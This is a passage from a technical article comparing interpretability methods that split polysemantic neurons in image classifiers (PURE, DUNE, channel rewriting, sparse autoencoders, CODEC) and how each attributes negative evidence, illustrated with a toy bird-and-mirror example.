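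Dreyer and colleagues applied PURE to neurons in the second-to-last layers of ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, including the one for lipstick and wild boar. To evaluate the groups, they cropped each image to the part that activated the neuron and used CLIP to measure distances between the crops. PURE's groups were tighter and further apart than groups made by clustering the layer's activations, and came close to those made by clustering the crops directly with DINOv2. Activations do worse because they reflect everything in the image. For a neuron that detects vegetation on the horizon, the layer's activations can differ greatly between two photos just because one also contains an aeroplane.

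PURE doesn't reduce accuracy, because it doesn't change the network. However, it must assign each photo to one virtual neuron, which works for the cat photos but not for the photo of the bird on the car mirror. The contributions in that photo add up to (0.8, 0.8, 0.4), which is equally far from both centres. Computing the contributions separately at each position would solve this.

The number of clusters is harder to choose. K-means with two clusters will split every neuron in two, even one that fires only for dogs, and a reader could then mistake "dogs facing left" for a second meaning. One of PURE's examples separates white spots on dark round objects from white spots on birds' wings, which may or may not count as two concepts. *SPICE* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) removes this choice by determining the number of clusters for each neuron automatically. It also avoids propagation rules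 tied to one kind of network, so it can compare polysemantic neurons in convolutional networks and transformers, and across depths.

### Giving each meaning its own channel

Virtual neurons are labels on photos and correspond to nothing in the network, so they can't be switched off or visualised on their own. In *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hesse and colleagues instead rewrite the weights so that each meaning gets a real channel.

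Their search starts from classes. A channel is relevant to a class if its share of the class's logit exceeds a threshold in enough of that class's training images. If a channel is relevant to two classes, they compare the inputs from the layer below that drive it in each class, as with the digital clock and the cauliflower. The channel counts as polysemantic if the cosine similarity between the two sets of inputs is under 0.5. For the beak and the mirror, it would be about 0.06.

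This search could miss the neurons that cause misleading negative evidence. In the made-up network, the car logit is 3*q*, so *p* has a positive share only in "bird" and would never become a candidate. The response of *p* to mirrors is a by-product that no class uses. The search would find *p* only if the network also used it to recognise cars, for example with *car* = *p* + 2*q*.

Once they have found a channel, they insert an extra layer with three new channels in its place. The first keeps all the original incoming weights except those that mainly serve the second concept. The second does the reverse. Weights that serve neither concept in particular now appear twice, so the third channel holds one copy of them and feeds into the original channel with a weight of −1. For *p* this gives

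beak part = 0.8*t* + 0.2*s*

mirror part = 0.8*g* + 0.2*s*

remainder = 0.2*s*

*p* = beak part + mirror part − remainder

The sum is the old *p* for any input, so the network's predictions and accuracy don't change.

Hesse and colleagues tested this on every channel in the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50 that met their criterion. On images of its own concept, each new channel's activation averaged 114 or 125 percent of the original's. On images of the other concept, it averaged −9 or −21 percent. The remainder was close to zero. The separation is good, but the negative values can mislead a reader who interprets the sign of each part separately. With the larger pair of figures and a weight of −1.5, a photo of a mirror would contribute −1.88 to the "cat" score through the mirror part and +0.32 through the beak part. The beak part would appear to be evidence for "cat", even though the photo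 contains no beak.

The method needs class labels and handles two concepts at a time. Bağcı and colleagues, whose group overlaps with Hesse and colleagues', removed both restrictions in DUNE. Without using labels, they collect the positions or image patches that activate a neuron most, and compute how much each neuron in the layer below contributed to each activation. They scale each resulting vector of contributions to length 1, so that the clustering depends on which neurons contributed, not how strongly. The clustering method, HDBSCAN, determines the number of clusters from the data and can leave ambiguous points unassigned.

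DUNE then divides the neuron's incoming weights among its parts. If a lower neuron contributes clearly more to one cluster than to the others, the whole weight goes to that part. If a group of clusters wins together, they share the weight equally, and if there is no clear winner, all the parts do. The bias is divided too, so the parts always add up to the original. In the example, *t* goes to the beak part and *g* to the mirror part, while *s* is split:

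beak part = 0.8*t* + 0.1*s*

mirror part = 0.8*g* + 0.1*s*

No remainder is needed. A mirror now gives the mirror part 0.9 and the beak part 0.1. The table shows how the three methods divide the −1.5 that the mirror contributes to the cat logit.

| Method | Through the beak part | Through the mirror part | Through the remainder | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PURE | 0 | −1.5 | none | −1.5 |
| Hesse and colleagues | −0.3 | −1.5 | +0.3 | −1.5 |
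| DUNE | −0.15 | −1.35 | none | −1.5 |

All three correctly assign the penalty to the mirror. For the parrot, the first two columns swap. The small entries come from *s*, which both meanings use, and they would grow if beaks and mirrors shared more of the layer below. If they shared all of it, looking one layer down would not help, and the search would have to go deeper.

The methods also miss one kind of negative evidence. They sort the inputs that excite a neuron, so they can explain a blue patch that excites a neuron with a negative weight, as the mirror does. But a patch can also turn blue by inhibiting a neuron that supports the class, which is how an encoded absence works. A Leonberger's snout lowers the activation of the Border Collie channel, so it won't appear among the images that activate that channel most, and no cluster will represent it. PURE and DUNE both start from the most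 activating images, though sorting the most inhibiting ones in the same way seems a natural extension.

### Replacing the neurons with sparse units

A sparse autoencoder gives up on the neurons and describes the layer in new units. It is a small network, trained separately, that approximates the layer's activations *h* as a sum of learned directions *d*ₖ:

*h* ≈ *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *z*ₖ*d*ₖ

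There are usually several times as many units as neurons, and training pushes most of the *z* values to zero for any one input, in the hope that each unit will stand for one concept. If *w* holds a class's weights, unit *k* contributes *z*ₖ⟨*w*, *d*ₖ⟩ to the class's logit. The part that the approximation misses, *r*, contributes ⟨*w*, *r*⟩, which is not attributed to any concept.

In the last hidden layer of the made-up network, with neurons in the order *c*, *p*, *q*, a perfect autoencoder would find a beak direction (0, 1, 0) and a mirror direction (0, 1, 1). The mirror unit then contributes −1.5 to "cat" and 2 − 3 = −1 to "bird", which combines the error and its correction. The unit therefore identifies the concept directly but doesn't show which neurons produce its effects. Mirrors lower the cat logit only because they share a neuron with beaks. To see this, we would have to look back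 at the neurons in the mirror direction and notice that the whole −1.5 comes from *p*.

Real autoencoders are far from perfect. Bağcı and colleagues compared several with DUNE on the last layer of DINOv2, using eight times as many units as neurons. In the table, coherence measures how alike a unit's most activating images are. The description score measures how well a single concept predicts the unit's activation across all images. The last two columns show ImageNet accuracy when the method's reconstruction replaces the original activations, and how much of the activations' variation the reconstruction preserves.

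| Units | Coherence | Description score | Accuracy | Variation preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 36.2 | 10.5 | 84.3% | 100% |
| Basic sparse autoencoder | 19.3 | 10.8 | 77.6% | 47.8% |
| JumpReLU autoencoder | 22.6 | 8.1 | 84.3% | 99.97% |
| Matching Pursuit autoencoder | 56.9 | 31.8 | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| DUNE | 64.9 | 34.1 | 84.3% | 100% |

The autoencoder that preserved nearly everything had units no easier to describe than the original neurons, and the ones with clear units lost accuracy. DUNE avoids this trade-off because its parts add up to the original neuron by construction. A panel of vision-language models that judged the top images ranked DUNE second, behind a simpler factorisation method that cut accuracy to 78.3 percent. DUNE's parts are active most of the time and sometimes negative, whereas an autoencoder describes each input with a few active units. Different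 neurons can have parts for the same concept, so a mirror penalty may be spread across many neurons.

Shi and colleagues list further failures of sparse autoencoders, several of which would affect a negative score. One concept may split into several units, such as "chrome mirror" and "mirror on a red car" instead of "mirror", each with a small share of the −1.5. A general unit may fail to activate wherever a more specific one does, which would move the penalty from "mirror" to something like "taxi". Two training runs on the same data can produce different units, so the label on a blue patch may depend on the random seed. Autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points also scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard tests, so a good score on such a test is weak evidence that a unit matches anything the network uses.

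The units can themselves be polysemantic, which would bring back the original problem. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports hidden polysemanticity and redundancy in autoencoders trained on language models. DUNE was somewhat more stable than the autoencoders in Bağcı and colleagues' comparison. Its parts were 92 percent similar across repeated runs on the same data, compared with 87 percent for an autoencoder designed to be stable.

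Another option is to train the autoencoder on neurons' contributions to the output. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) do this with CODEC, a method described in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*. They ran all 50,000 ImageNet validation images through ResNet-50 and used Integrated Gradients to compute each channel's contribution to the highest logit. A sparse autoencoder then found groups of channels, called modes, that tend to contribute together. The modes reconstructed the contributions with an average *R*² of 0.85, and they matched ImageNet classes better than modes found from activations. Disabling the 2 percent of channels that mattered most in the two modes for "black widow" greatly reduced accuracy on that class but left other classes largely unaffected.

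CODEC seems suited to negative evidence because its contributions have signs. Melander and colleagues examined these signs before searching for modes. In early layers, channels with large positive contributions also tended to have large negative ones, but this link weakened with depth, and late channels mostly pushed one way. A late channel can still have several meanings. After the last convolutional layer, ResNet-50 averages each channel over the image and multiplies the result by one weight per class, so everything that excites the channel pushes a given class in the same direction. For example, *P* contributes −1.5 to "cat" whether it responds to a beak or a mirror.

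Melander and colleagues kept only the positive contributions for the modes and left the negative ones to future work. Their method would set the −1.5 in the cat photo to zero before passing it to the autoencoder. Their standard target for image classifiers is also the network's top class, whereas people often use negative evidence to ask why the network rejected some other class.

### A new label or a new score

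Splitting *p* does not change the ordinary heatmap. Both parts inherit the weight of −1.5 in the cat logit, so the mirror still scores −1.5 and the patch is just as blue. The split makes the label more specific, changing it from "through *p*" to "through the mirror part of *p*". The mirror and beak parts have the same weight because they were one neuron, which had a single weight in the cat logit. Determining whether mirrors warranted a penalty of their own still requires examining the training data.

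With separate channels, however, the parts can have separate weights. Using DUNE's parts, the cat logit is

*cat* = 3*c* − 1.5 × beak part − 1.5 × mirror part

Deleting the last term raises the logit for the cat beside the car from 1.5 to 2.85, and the mirror's score shrinks from −1.5 to −0.15. The parrot's beak still scores −1.35. This edit changes the network as well as its explanation, so accuracy is no longer guaranteed to stay the same. For a photo of a car with no cat, the cat logit rises from −1.5 to −0.15, which makes the network more likely to wrongly report a cat unless something else keeps that logit low.

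The same edit would backfire in the bird logit, where the mirror part adds 2 and *q* subtracts 3 to compensate. If we delete the mirror part's weight and leave *q* alone, the logit for the bird on the car mirror falls from 1 to −1, and the mirror's score goes from −1 to −2.8. A correction has to be removed along with the error it corrects, so anyone who edits a split network needs to know which neurons were compensating for the removed part. A label on a single neuron doesn't include that information.

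Bağcı and colleagues come closest to such an edit, in a model that writes captions for images. They asked the model whether a photo contained a cake and found the DUNE parts that most favoured "Yes" over "No". They then pushed those parts to negative values and had the model write a caption. At several levels of cake removal, the new captions kept more of the other things in the scene than when they pushed whole neurons or the units of four sparse autoencoders. This suggests that editing parts has less effect on unrelated content. But they examined only parts that supported the cake, not parts that counted against it.

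None of the experiments described here measured negative evidence before and after splitting. Methods that preserve the network keep the total score the same by construction, so comparing totals would be pointless. A useful study would take many blue regions, split the neurons behind them, and measure how much of the negative score comes through meanings that the training labels don't justify. It could then edit the weights that carry this part of the score, along with any corrections that depend on them, and report the new heatmaps and accuracy.
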